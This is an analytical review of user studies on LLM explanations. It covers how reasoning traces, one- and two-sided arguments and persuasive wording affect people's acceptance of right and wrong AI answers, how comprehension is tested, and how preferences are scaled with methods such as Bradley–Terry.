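Palod and colleagues recruited high school graduates online and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The researchers deliberately included four right answers and four wrong ones, so the AI's accuracy was 50%. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

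One of the five groups of 25 people saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either R1's raw reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided and two-sided texts after the fact, with a limit of 250 words per side.

The paper gives precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, which is the same as *R*. Because half the answers were right, precision equals *R* ÷ (*R* + *W*), which means that:

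*W* = *R* × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

The group that saw only the answer had a recall of 60.9% and a precision of 53.3%, so *W* = 60.9 × 46.7 ÷ 53.3, or about 53%. The table gives *W* for every group, calculated the same way.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53% | 8 | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58% | 17 | 58.3% |
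| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52% | 13 | 56.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% | 21 | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 21 | 60.4% |

The one-sided explanation made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, which is the clearest sign of bias in the table. With the two-sided explanation, people accepted about 57% of answers overall, the same as with the answer alone, but they accepted more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones.

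### Does only the two-sided text help?

People told right answers from wrong ones equally well with the two-sided text and the reasoning trace, so Palod and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided text improved this ability. Accuracy was the same for both, and with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, equal accuracy means an equal gap between *R* and *W*.

Another common measure of discrimination, *d′* ("d-prime"), gives the same verdict. It converts each rate into a position on a bell curve and takes the difference:

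*d′* = *z*(*R*) − *z*(*W*)

On this measure the trace scores 0.57, the two-sided text 0.54 and the answer alone 0.19.

Compared with the answer alone, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by 2, although the paper describes it as pushing people to accept answers indiscriminately. The paper also reports both acceptance rates directly, and these figures differ from the derived ones by up to about 1.5 points. In the directly reported figures, people who read the summary accepted more right answers than the answer-only group (66.0% against 60.4%) and fewer wrong ones (51.0% against 54.2%). The paper says only the two-sided text produced this pattern.

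The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation, but the paper states that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust over this baseline. With the one-sided explanation, people did accept more wrong answers, but false trust fell to 43.9% because the increase in accepted right answers was larger.

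The trace and the two-sided text do differ in bias. People who read the two-sided text accepted about 8 fewer of every 100 wrong answers than people who read the trace, and also about 8 fewer of every 100 right ones. When half the answers are wrong, the two-sided text is better if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it probably would with a drug dose. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates, accepting a wrong answer would have to do about nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one for the two-sided text to be better. This is only a rough guide, because people would probably accept more of such an AI's answers.

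All these differences are also uncertain. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is around 7 points, even if every judgement is treated as independent. The drop in accepted wrong answers from 53% to 47% is smaller than that, and the main text gives no significance tests. The data are consistent with two-sided explanations helping, but they don't establish it, and they don't show that traces and summaries fail to help.

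Participants also said whether they could solve each problem. When they said they could not, the situation the experiment was meant to simulate, accuracy was 58.9% with the trace, 56.7% with the two-sided text and 46.7% with the answer alone. The two-sided text did best, at 64.0%, when people thought they might solve the problem given more time.

In this experiment, people's ratings of the traces tracked acceptance much better than accuracy. When people said a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of the answers but judged only 55.8% correctly. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. They gave these ratings after deciding whether the answer was right, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

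### Persuasive wording

If an explanation can raise acceptance without improving judgement, more persuasive wording might make this worse. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested this with 320 people recruited online, in eight groups of 40. Half predicted whether a person earned above a certain income, and half whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction and a table of facts about each person. Some groups got no explanation, and the others got one that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

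The neutral explanation produced the clearest increase in reliance compared with the prediction alone (p = 0.03), although the researchers had expected stronger persuasion to increase reliance and reduce accuracy. The increase was weaker with mild persuasion, and reliance tapered off with extreme wording, perhaps because people found the exaggeration unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions (p = 0.44).

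An exploratory analysis split the cases by whether GPT-4o was right. In every condition, people followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. But explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, which helps explain why accuracy barely changed. GPT-4o was right in roughly 70% of cases, so if an explanation raised reliance on both right and wrong predictions by 5 percentage points, accuracy would rise by only 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. If reliance on wrong predictions rose by more than 5 points, the gain would be smaller.

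This is better evidence of bias than the exam experiment because the sample is much larger and the researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance. It also agrees with *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. If a bank tells its LLM to write neutrally, that may not prevent overreliance, since neutral text increased reliance here.

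### Where explanations improved decisions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more encouraging result with logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Eighty university students each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose six questions that the AI got right and four that it got wrong. The students earned money for every correct answer.

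| What students saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and LLM explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Recovery means that a student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the correct one. This is harder than only judging an answer wrong, the task in the exam experiment. Greater compliance would have increased agreement but reduced recovery. Both rose with the LLM explanation, so compliance alone can't explain the result. Students who read the explanation were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

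Each group had only 20 students, but the advantage in accuracy was large and statistically significant against every alternative. The comparison with experts is less impressive than it looks, because the expert texts came from an earlier study in which researchers had shortened the explanations in a commercial preparation guide to at most two sentences and had written the ones for incorrect options themselves.

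*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and one or two scans. A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

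| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over control (points) | Followed when diagnosis and explanation were right | Followed when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step format gave a significant gain over the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). It also beat the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points and the ranked list by 9.7. The radiologists rated the three formats as similarly helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference.

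Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's mistakes. The last column supports this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the ranked list. But radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses with either step-by-step reasoning or the bare diagnosis. GPT-4 did not make the same mistakes in every format, so the percentages aren't fully comparable. Still, they don't suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors they would have missed with a bare diagnosis.

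Part of the gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed one more case out of 20 correctly when prompted to reason step by step than with the standard prompt. If that turned a case most radiologists got wrong into one most got right, it could raise their accuracy by up to 5 percentage points.

The researchers checked for this in two ways. A regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right still favoured step-by-step reasoning over the bare diagnosis (p = 0.016). They also analysed only the cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, accuracy was 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the ranked list and 90% with the bare diagnosis, and the step-by-step format had no significant effect. They argue, reasonably, that the second check excludes cases where AI support made a larger difference. The experiment is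 good evidence for using the step-by-step prompt, but weaker evidence that reading the reasoning helped.

GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists. Radiologists in the step-by-step group would have scored higher, on average, if they had copied its diagnosis every time.

### Can readers check the reasoning?

One explanation for the mixed results is that LLM text improves decisions when readers can check it. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can compare each claim with the passage. A radiologist can compare a claim with the scan. Palod and colleagues, by contrast, picked people who could not easily verify the answers. The income and exam-result predictions were even harder to verify, because the facts in the table don't determine whether someone earned above the threshold or passed the course.

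This fits the broad pattern, but several details count against it. Cohen and colleagues also ran experiments with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Everything needed to check the answer is again on the page, but in an experiment with 100 students, accuracy was no better with an LLM explanation than with the answer alone. Students who read the explanation recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any format, though the differences in recovery between formats narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055).

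In a smaller experiment, 27 students saw the AI's answer to each puzzle first and then an explanation, either LLM text or a heat map. The answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. After the explanation, accuracy was 48.8%, but average confidence had risen from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people may struggle to translate a verbal explanation back into shapes. If so, how easily readers can match the text to the evidence matters more than whether the evidence is available.

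The radiologists had the evidence and training to judge the explanations, but they don't seem to have relied much on the quality of the reasoning. In the step-by-step group, they followed 94.0% of correct diagnoses with a faulty explanation and 90.8% of those with a sound one. Some may have recognised the correct diagnosis without needing the text, and so checked the answer rather than the reasoning.

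Knowing the subject can also make an explanation redundant. When participants in the exam experiment said they knew the answer immediately, they judged 80.0% of the AI's answers correctly without an explanation and 63.6% with a reasoning trace. Few judgements fall into this category, so the lower accuracy with a trace may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the trace helped. Explanations may be most useful to people who can follow an argument but could not have produced it.

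Alternatively, the content of the LSAT explanations may have made the difference. The prompt asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every answer option in one or two sentences and to say how it related to the argument. When the AI chose wrongly, students still had a comment on the correct option and could see that it fitted better. For the visual puzzles, the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for three or four lines on the best choice only. The two-sided text in the exam experiment likewise gave people reasons to doubt the AI's answer.

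The ranked list in the radiology experiment does not fit this account easily, since it covered five options and led radiologists to follow more wrong diagnoses. In Spitzer and colleagues' printed example, however, the comments present the first diagnosis as the best fit and the others as less likely, which is more like a long argument for one answer than a fair comparison. Spitzer and colleagues also suggest that a list of five can seem complete, so doctors stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it.

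When readers can't check the reasoning, they may still learn from how earlier advice turned out. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students saw the correct answer after each conversation. When they disagreed with the consistently wrong assistant, the share who gave in fell from 56% to 35% over the first four conversations. In later experiments without this feedback, assistants that had always been wrong were as persuasive as assistants that had always been right. However, participants in the persuasive-wording experiment relied more on wrong predictions when they had an explanation, even though they saw the correct answer after every case.

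Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't isolate the cause, because the LSAT and puzzle studies differed in the task, the AI model and the type of explanation. A better test would use the same LSAT questions and AI answers for everyone. Half the students would read a comment on every option, and half would read only an argument for the AI's choice. Within each half, only some students could look back at the passage while deciding. If checking the passage is what matters, explanations should improve discrimination mainly for students who can see it. If the comments on other options matter more, students who read them should do better even when the passage is hidden.

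## Measuring comprehension

People can judge an AI's answer correctly without understanding the explanation, for example because they already know the subject. Researchers who want to know what readers understood have to ask about the explanation itself or set a task that depends on it. Many only ask readers how well they think they understood.

### Six measures for one refused loan

The table applies six measures to Anna, the rejected loan applicant, whose letter named the factors that counted for and against her but gave no numbers.

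| Measure | Sample item | Right answer | What a right answer proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One self-rating | "I understand why the bank refused me" (1 to 5) | None | Nothing; a high rating means only that she feels she understands |
| Multi-item scale | The same statement, plus "I could explain this decision to a friend" and "I know what counted against me" | None | Nothing; the average measures the same feeling with less noise |
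| Factual question | "Which counted in your favour: your debts, your time in your job or your payment record?" | Payment record | She can find or remember what the letter contained |
| Question about what the text leaves out | "Halving your debts would have got you the loan. True, false or impossible to tell from the letter?" | Impossible to tell | She knows where the letter's information ends |
| Prediction | "If you had been in your job for three years, with everything else unchanged, would the bank have approved you?" | No | She can anticipate the model in this case, unless she guessed |
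| New task without help | "Put these three new applicants in order of risk, without looking at your letter" | The model's order | She knows something about the model that she can use elsewhere |

A longer rating scale mainly reduces random error. If *k* is the number of statements and *r* is the average correlation between them, a standard formula gives the scale's reliability, where 1 means no random error:

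reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, one statement has a reliability of 0.5 and three combined have a reliability of 0.75. But if Anna confidently misunderstands the letter, using three statements only measures her false confidence more precisely.

If a letter tells an applicant that her high debts counted against her, a factual question about the reason tests only whether she read the letter. It may not test even that, since most people would guess that high debts count against an applicant. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), an experiment on how coding agents affect programmers' understanding, checked for this problem. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to fit question templates to each participant's code, then asked two students to answer 12 questions without seeing the code. Good scores from the students would have meant that the wording gave the answers away.

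Questions with few options also reward guessing. If everyone who doesn't know the answer picks at random, then:

share who know = (share correct − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

If 60% of readers get a yes-or-no prediction right, only about 20% knew the answer, assuming the others guessed at random. A score well below chance suggests that many readers share the same wrong belief.

Readers may get a prediction question wrong because the explanation doesn't contain enough information to answer it. Before attributing a low score to poor comprehension, researchers should check that an expert can answer the question from the text alone.

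The best evidence that people have learned something is how well they do a new task without help, as in the chess experiment. This test still needs a comparison group, since a retired loan officer could rank the applicants well without reading any letter. The task can also be about the models themselves. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants had to choose which of three models would be most accurate on unseen data and rate their own comprehension.

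Test scores can mislead when a study has few participants and few questions. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) gave 18 computer science students three multiple-choice questions on each page of a system that explains the inner workings of language models. Students with more LLM experience did not score significantly higher (correlation 0.30, p = 0.23), and the paper took this as a sign that the system had helped novices catch up. But with 18 people, a study would usually miss a real correlation of that size.

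### A gain in perceived understanding

Truss and colleagues measured understanding with one self-rating and trust with another. Their participants rated seven visualisations with and without LLM text. The visualisations, which included SHAP and LIME charts and heat maps, explained models that predicted, among other things, people's jobs from their biographies, credit risk, heart attacks and faults in circuit boards. Truss and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 128 people in August 2026 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants.

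GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the texts. Each explained what the model was for, how to read the chart, what the chart showed in this case and what that meant in practice. The researchers had also run the same survey in October 2025 with 63 other people and texts by the older GPT-4o.

| Participants | LLM | Number | Gain in perceived understanding | Gain in trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main sample | GPT-5.6 Sol | 128 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
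| Those who passed every check | GPT-5.6 Sol | 75 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Earlier sample | GPT-4o | 63 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Those who passed every check | GPT-4o | 41 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

All the gains, measured in points on five-point scales, were statistically significant. In the main sample, perceived understanding rose for every visualisation, by between 0.19 points for the biographies and 0.53 for the circuit board. The larger gains with GPT-4o don't show that it explains better, because the two samples were made up of different people and taken at different times.

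In the main sample, 53 of the 128 people failed at least one of the two attention checks or the honesty question. The gains were slightly larger among the 75 who passed all three, so careless answers probably didn't create them. Questions about the material can also help identify people who aren't reading it. In an online survey reported in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), 67.4% of the people suspected of using an LLM to answer passed a basic comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the others.

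The ratings in the main sample are harder to interpret. People spent only 5.3% longer on pages with an LLM text, not a significant difference, although the circuit-board text was nearly 200 words long. They may have spent less time working out the charts, or they may have skimmed the texts. People who found the texts more helpful did not gain more in perceived understanding than others (correlation −0.01).

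The texts also contained reasons to trust the models that had little to do with understanding them. The prompt required GPT-5.6 Sol to include relevant improvements in accuracy, so the circuit-board text ended with results from an earlier study, in which heat maps had raised the share of defects that inspectors caught from 82% to 93%. The version without the text had no comparable information. The circuit board had the largest gain in perceived understanding and one of the two largest gains in trust.

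### Did understanding cause the trust?

Truss and colleagues wanted to know whether the texts raised trust by raising understanding. They used mediation analysis, a method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. For each person, they averaged the ratings across the seven visualisations, with and without the text, and took the difference. They then fitted a line through these differences, with an adjustment for each person's average level of perceived understanding:

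change in trust = *c′* + *b* × change in perceived understanding

The average change in perceived understanding, *a*, was 0.351. The slope *b* was 0.682, so a person whose perceived understanding rose by one point more than someone else's tended to gain about 0.68 points more in trust. The total gain in trust, *c*, then splits into two parts:

*c* = *c′* + *a* × *b*

0.255 = 0.016 + 0.239

About 94% of the gain in trust (0.239 of 0.255) was associated with the gain in perceived understanding. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.239 was 0.115 to 0.380, and the remaining 0.016 was indistinguishable from zero. The split was similar in the GPT-4o sample.

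The researchers varied only whether people saw a text and did not vary understanding separately, so *b* is only a correlation between two changes of opinion. It does not show that people trusted the models more because they understood them better.

Suppose the texts only make a good impression, which is stronger on some people than on others. The impression raises each person's rating of understanding by some amount, 0.35 points on average, and their rating of trust by 0.73 times that amount. The average gain in trust would be about 0.255 points, *b* would be 0.73 and *c′* would be zero. The analysis would attribute the entire gain in trust to understanding, even though understanding played no part.

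People may also feel that they understand a system because they trust it, rather than the other way round. In a rough calculation from the published figures, with the two ratings swapped, trust accounts for about 0.22 of the 0.35-point gain in perceived understanding. The data can't show which direction is right, or whether both are wrong. Asking for both ratings together on the same scale makes this worse, because someone who has just chosen 4 for one statement may choose 4 for the next out of habit.

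Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't establish a cause and that a logical-sounding text may have created an illusion of understanding. They recommend adding comprehension checks and error-detection tasks. A better experiment would give everyone the same texts and train a random half, with practice questions and feedback, until they could answer questions about the model. If a later test confirmed that the training had worked, a difference in trust between the halves would be much better evidence of a cause. Trust might well fall, since people who understand a bad model should trust it less.

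### Reading a cancer risk

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, measured comprehension with both a test and self-ratings. They explained predictions by QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's cancer risk, to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. The explanatory text came from a template, so the results apply more to prose explanations in general than to LLM-generated ones.

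One invented patient was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, little appetite and difficulty swallowing. QCancer put her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer at 31.9%. Each participant saw explanations for four patients, two with a SHAP chart and two with a simpler method called Occlusion-1, shown to half of them as a chart and to the other half as text. Occlusion-1 resets one factor to a healthy baseline, leaves the rest alone and records how much the risk changes:

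score = predicted risk − predicted risk with that factor reset

The text version for this patient began "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793%". This sentence is easy to read but also easy to misinterpret. The six scores in her explanation add up to about 108 percentage points, more than three times her total risk. The sum is not an error. The scores overlap because resetting any one of several factors would remove much of her risk. A reader who takes each score as that factor's share of the risk has therefore misunderstood all of them.

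In the comprehension test, participants chose from four definitions of a percentage in the explanation, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. One wrong option was "the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature". The right option closely matched a note they had just seen above the explanation. Participants also rated how well they understood each explanation from 0 to 10.

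| | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating, SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Self-rating, Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Self-rating, Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 |
| Chose the right definition, SHAP | 32% | 24% |
| Chose the right definition, Occlusion-1 | 24% | 39% |

The percentages are converted from the odds Rago and colleagues report. Only the students' 39% was reliably better than chance. Corrected for guessing, it suggests that about 19% of them knew the answer. Both groups felt they understood the text better than the SHAP chart. The public also rated the text about a point higher than the chart of the same Occlusion-1 scores, but the students did not.

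The test results for Occlusion-1 combine the chart and the text, so they don't show whether the text improved comprehension. They show only that people who gave middling or fairly high ratings did badly overall. Rago and colleagues suggest that the test may have been too hard to reveal differences. Results from an easier question support this. Although few people could identify what the biggest number meant, 72% of the public and 86% of the students found it at least three times out of four when asked to name the most important factor for each patient.

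### Following an LLM through a trust graph

The user study in *LLM4Trust* found that LLM reasoning raised readers' accuracy and confidence on 12 questions about trust graphs, which are networks whose arrows show how much one person trusts another. For example, if Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Carol, a reader may have to estimate how far Alice would trust Carol. The questions and their correct answers came from records of a real online community.

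The 20 volunteers had basic mathematical knowledge but were new to the subject. Each answered every question twice, once with only the graph and once with both the graph and an LLM's step-by-step reasoning. The researchers hid the LLM's final answer so that the volunteers would have to read the reasoning. With the reasoning, accuracy rose by 28.97% and confidence, measured on a four-point scale, rose by 24.73%.

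These are probably relative increases. Twenty people answering 12 questions give 240 answers per condition, and a difference of exactly 28.97 percentage points would not be a whole number of answers. A relative increase of 28.97% would, for example, raise accuracy from 50% without the reasoning to about 64% with it.

Hiding the final answer makes this a better test than showing it, but the last step of the reasoning may have made the answer obvious. The volunteers could then have answered correctly by following one argument, without learning how to handle another graph. Seeing each question twice may also have helped them. The three LLMs that wrote the reasoning were right only about two-thirds of the time on a much larger set of questions from the same community, and the reported averages don't separate sound reasoning from faulty reasoning. Testing the volunteers on new graphs with no reasoning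 would have shown whether they had learned the method.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises the classic experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, in which people felt they knew how everyday objects such as bicycles and zips work, but their confidence fell sharply when they had to explain them in detail. The paper also describes work by Michael Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI model after reading explanations of it, but did badly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

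Researchers can test for the illusion by asking people to rate their understanding before and after a demanding question. Suppose Anna rates her understanding 5 out of 5, then has to write down how the bank got from her details to a refusal and realises she can't. If she then lowers her rating to 2, the three-point drop measures how much she had overestimated her understanding. A study that asks for the rating only once, as Truss and colleagues did, would record only her first rating and couldn't detect the overestimate.

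Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy with explanations written by GPT-4. Their 28 participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Hong and Roth told them to predict GPT-4's answer even if they thought it would be wrong.

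Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 predictions in each phase, a difference of two points could easily be chance. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time. Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations helped people predict the model, but these figures don't support that conclusion.

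The explanations removed about 5% of people's errors. Mayne and colleagues, who used the same measure with LLMs as predictors, found reductions of 11% to 37%. The comparison is rough because the models and questions were different, but it is consistent with the worry that people get less out of such texts than LLMs do.

The participants' notes suggest why the gain was small. Explanations helped when they contained a rule that also answered the new question. For example, one participant read that American school lunch programmes are for eligible students, which helped them predict GPT-4's answer about whether lunch was guaranteed. Other explanations contained a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the new answer. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example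 of how a persuasive explanation can mislead people.

### Where ratings and test scores agree

Self-ratings of comprehension are most accurate when the test covers information the explanation states explicitly. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people in Britain four kinds of explanation for predictions of disease risk. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about information it showed and one about information it left out. They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer", and "cannot infer" was always the correct answer for the statement about missing information.

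| Explanation | Right about what it showed | Right about what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of how two factors change the prediction | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of each factor's overall importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Sentence on what would have changed the result | 53% | 39% |
| The full model | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are estimates from the paper's regression results. Participants found the two charts easiest to understand, and they also understood the charts' contents best. But they scored lowest on questions about what the charts left out, well below the 33% that random answers would give. Participants who drew conclusions the bar chart didn't support were also more confident than those who recognized that it didn't support those conclusions.

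Some of these mistakes may have come from outside knowledge. One statement about the bar chart was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. The chart showed only how important each factor was, so the right answer was "cannot infer", but someone who knows that obesity is linked to diabetes might well have chosen "true". Such mistakes would still matter in practice, because a loan applicant who fills the gaps in a letter with common sense will sometimes be wrong about the bank's model.

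Ratings also seem to be more accurate when people have just worked with the material. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 33 developers rated how well they understood code they had written alone and code they had produced with an LLM. The researchers measured comprehension by the time taken per "mutation", a small deliberate change to a program, and higher ratings went with shorter times. When asked about generated code in general, all 33 agreed that they understand it less well than their own. Yet 18 of them gave the two pieces of code the same rating, so even here the answer depended on how the researchers asked.

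Tested comprehension can also improve without people noticing. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment with a university admissions model. Showing people how the model worked internally improved their objective understanding but had no significant effect on how well they felt they understood it. Xuan and colleagues mention information overload as a possible reason. A study that collected only ratings would not have detected the improvement.

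Comprehension can also change without acceptance changing. Munduku and Negre (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, gave 122 people recommendations for things like a film or a concert, each with the same six sentences of explanation in a different order. One version based the order on a profile of what that person had emphasised in earlier written answers. Others used another participant's profile or the average profile, and in one an LLM chose the order from the person's own profile.

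After the explanation disappeared from the screen, participants said whether they would accept the recommendation, then answered one question about a detail and one that required them to combine several facts. They got 86.5% right with the order based on their own earlier answers, 73.0% with the LLM's order, 66.0% with another person's profile and 63.9% with the average profile. The order had no reliable effect on acceptance.

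Because people could no longer see the explanation, these scores reflect memory as well as understanding. A 20-point gain from sentence order alone is surprisingly large, and other researchers should try to reproduce it before anyone relies on it.

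## Measuring preference

Readers may understand two explanations equally well and still prefer one. That preference matters to a bank choosing a format for its letters, but it can't replace a comprehension test. In the experiments with placebo explanations, people learned less from uninformative text than from useful text, yet reported similar satisfaction. The preferences readers report also depend on how researchers ask about them.

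### Ways to ask

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of four letters Anna, the rejected loan applicant, would rather have received.

| Method | What Anna does | What it costs her | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | Rates each letter from 1 to 5 | Four quick judgements | She gives three letters a 4, and other people use the scale differently |
| Forced choice | Sees two letters at a time and picks one | Six comparisons to cover every pair | When she doesn't care, she picks the one on the left |
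| Full ranking | Puts all four in order | She has to keep four texts in mind | The middle places may be guesses |
| Best-worst choice | Picks the best and the worst | Two choices after reading four letters | Nobody learns how she would order the other two |
| Interview | Talks through each letter and says what she would change | Perhaps an hour | Few people take part, and the interviewer has to interpret what they say |

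The explanation with the higher average rating may not be the one most people prefer. For example, three applicants might rate two explanations, a letter and a chart. Two give the letter 5 and the chart 4, and the third gives the letter 1 and the chart 5. The chart has the higher average, 4.33 against 3.67, though two of the three prefer the letter. The third applicant may feel more strongly than the others, or may just use more of the scale.

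Researchers can avoid this problem by counting how many people rated each explanation higher. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) did this with GPT-4's scores for LLM answers and recorded a tie whenever two answers had the same score, which is common on a five-point scale.

Forced choice does not allow ties. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), raters often agree with one another more in forced choice than in scoring because the task is easier. But people without a preference still have to choose something. Suppose 30% of applicants prefer the letter, 30% prefer the chart, and the other 40% have no preference and choose whatever is on the left. If the letter is always on the left, it wins 70% of the choices. Randomising the sides brings it back to 50%, but the result still hides the 40% without a preference, whom a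 "no preference" button would reveal.

The number of pairs also grows quickly. With *n* explanations there are *n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so ten explanations need 45 comparisons.

A full ranking covers every pair at once, but researchers can easily misread the share of first places. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), 12 people ranked three LLM texts about why a fact-checking model was uncertain. One text came from an ordinary prompt and two came from variants of a new method, so random rankings would have put the new method first 66.7% of the time. It came first for overall quality 67.8% of the time, which is close to chance, although the paper concludes that people consistently preferred it. It did somewhat better than chance on helpfulness (73.0%) and on avoiding repetition and irrelevance (76.2%).

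Best-worst choice is a compromise between pairs and rankings. As *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) explains, two choices from a set of four settle five of the six pairs. The best text beats the other three, and the worst also loses to the two in the middle. Each text then gets a score between −1 and 1:

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ times shown

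A letter that is best in five of its eight sets and worst in one scores (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5. The score depends on the other letters in those sets, since a mediocre letter will do well among bad ones. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), which used 718 such comparisons to measure how intense different compliments were, therefore showed each sentence in several sets with different alternatives. It cites earlier evidence that best-worst comparisons give more consistent results than direct ratings.

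None of the comparative methods shows whether people would be happy with the top-ranked option, since people can prefer one letter to three others even if all four are terrible. In an interview, participants can say whether they would be happy with it, and they can also suggest a format that wasn't among the options.

### From choices to a scale

Forced choices leave researchers with a list of wins and losses. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns this list into one number per explanation. Each explanation *i* has a positive strength s_i, and the probability that someone picks it over explanation *j* is:

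P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

If one explanation has twice the strength of another, people should prefer it two-thirds of the time. In the invented example below, 30 applicants compare an LLM-generated letter, a template and a chart, two at a time.

| Comparison | Actual choices | Choices the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| LLM letter against template | 20 to 10 | 18.8 to 11.2 |
| LLM letter against chart | 21 to 9 | 22.2 to 7.8 |
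| Template against chart | 20 to 10 | 18.8 to 11.2 |

The letter has 41 wins in total, the template 30 and the chart 19. Fitting the model means finding strengths that predict exactly these totals. Software can start with every strength at 1 and repeatedly apply this rule, where n_ij is the number of times people compared *i* with *j*:

new s_i = total wins of i / sum over all rivals j of [n_ij / (s_i + s_j)]

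In the first round, the sum for the letter is 30/2 + 30/2 = 30, so its new strength is 41/30, or 1.37. The template stays at 1.00 and the chart drops to 0.63. After more rounds, the strengths of the letter, template and chart settle at a ratio of 1.68 to 1 to 0.59. Only the ratios matter, because doubling every strength would not change the probabilities.

The predictions are within about one choice of the actual results, so a single scale describes these applicants well. Counting wins would have produced the same order here. The model is more useful when people see only some of the pairs, because it accounts for how much harder it is to beat a strong rival than a weak one.

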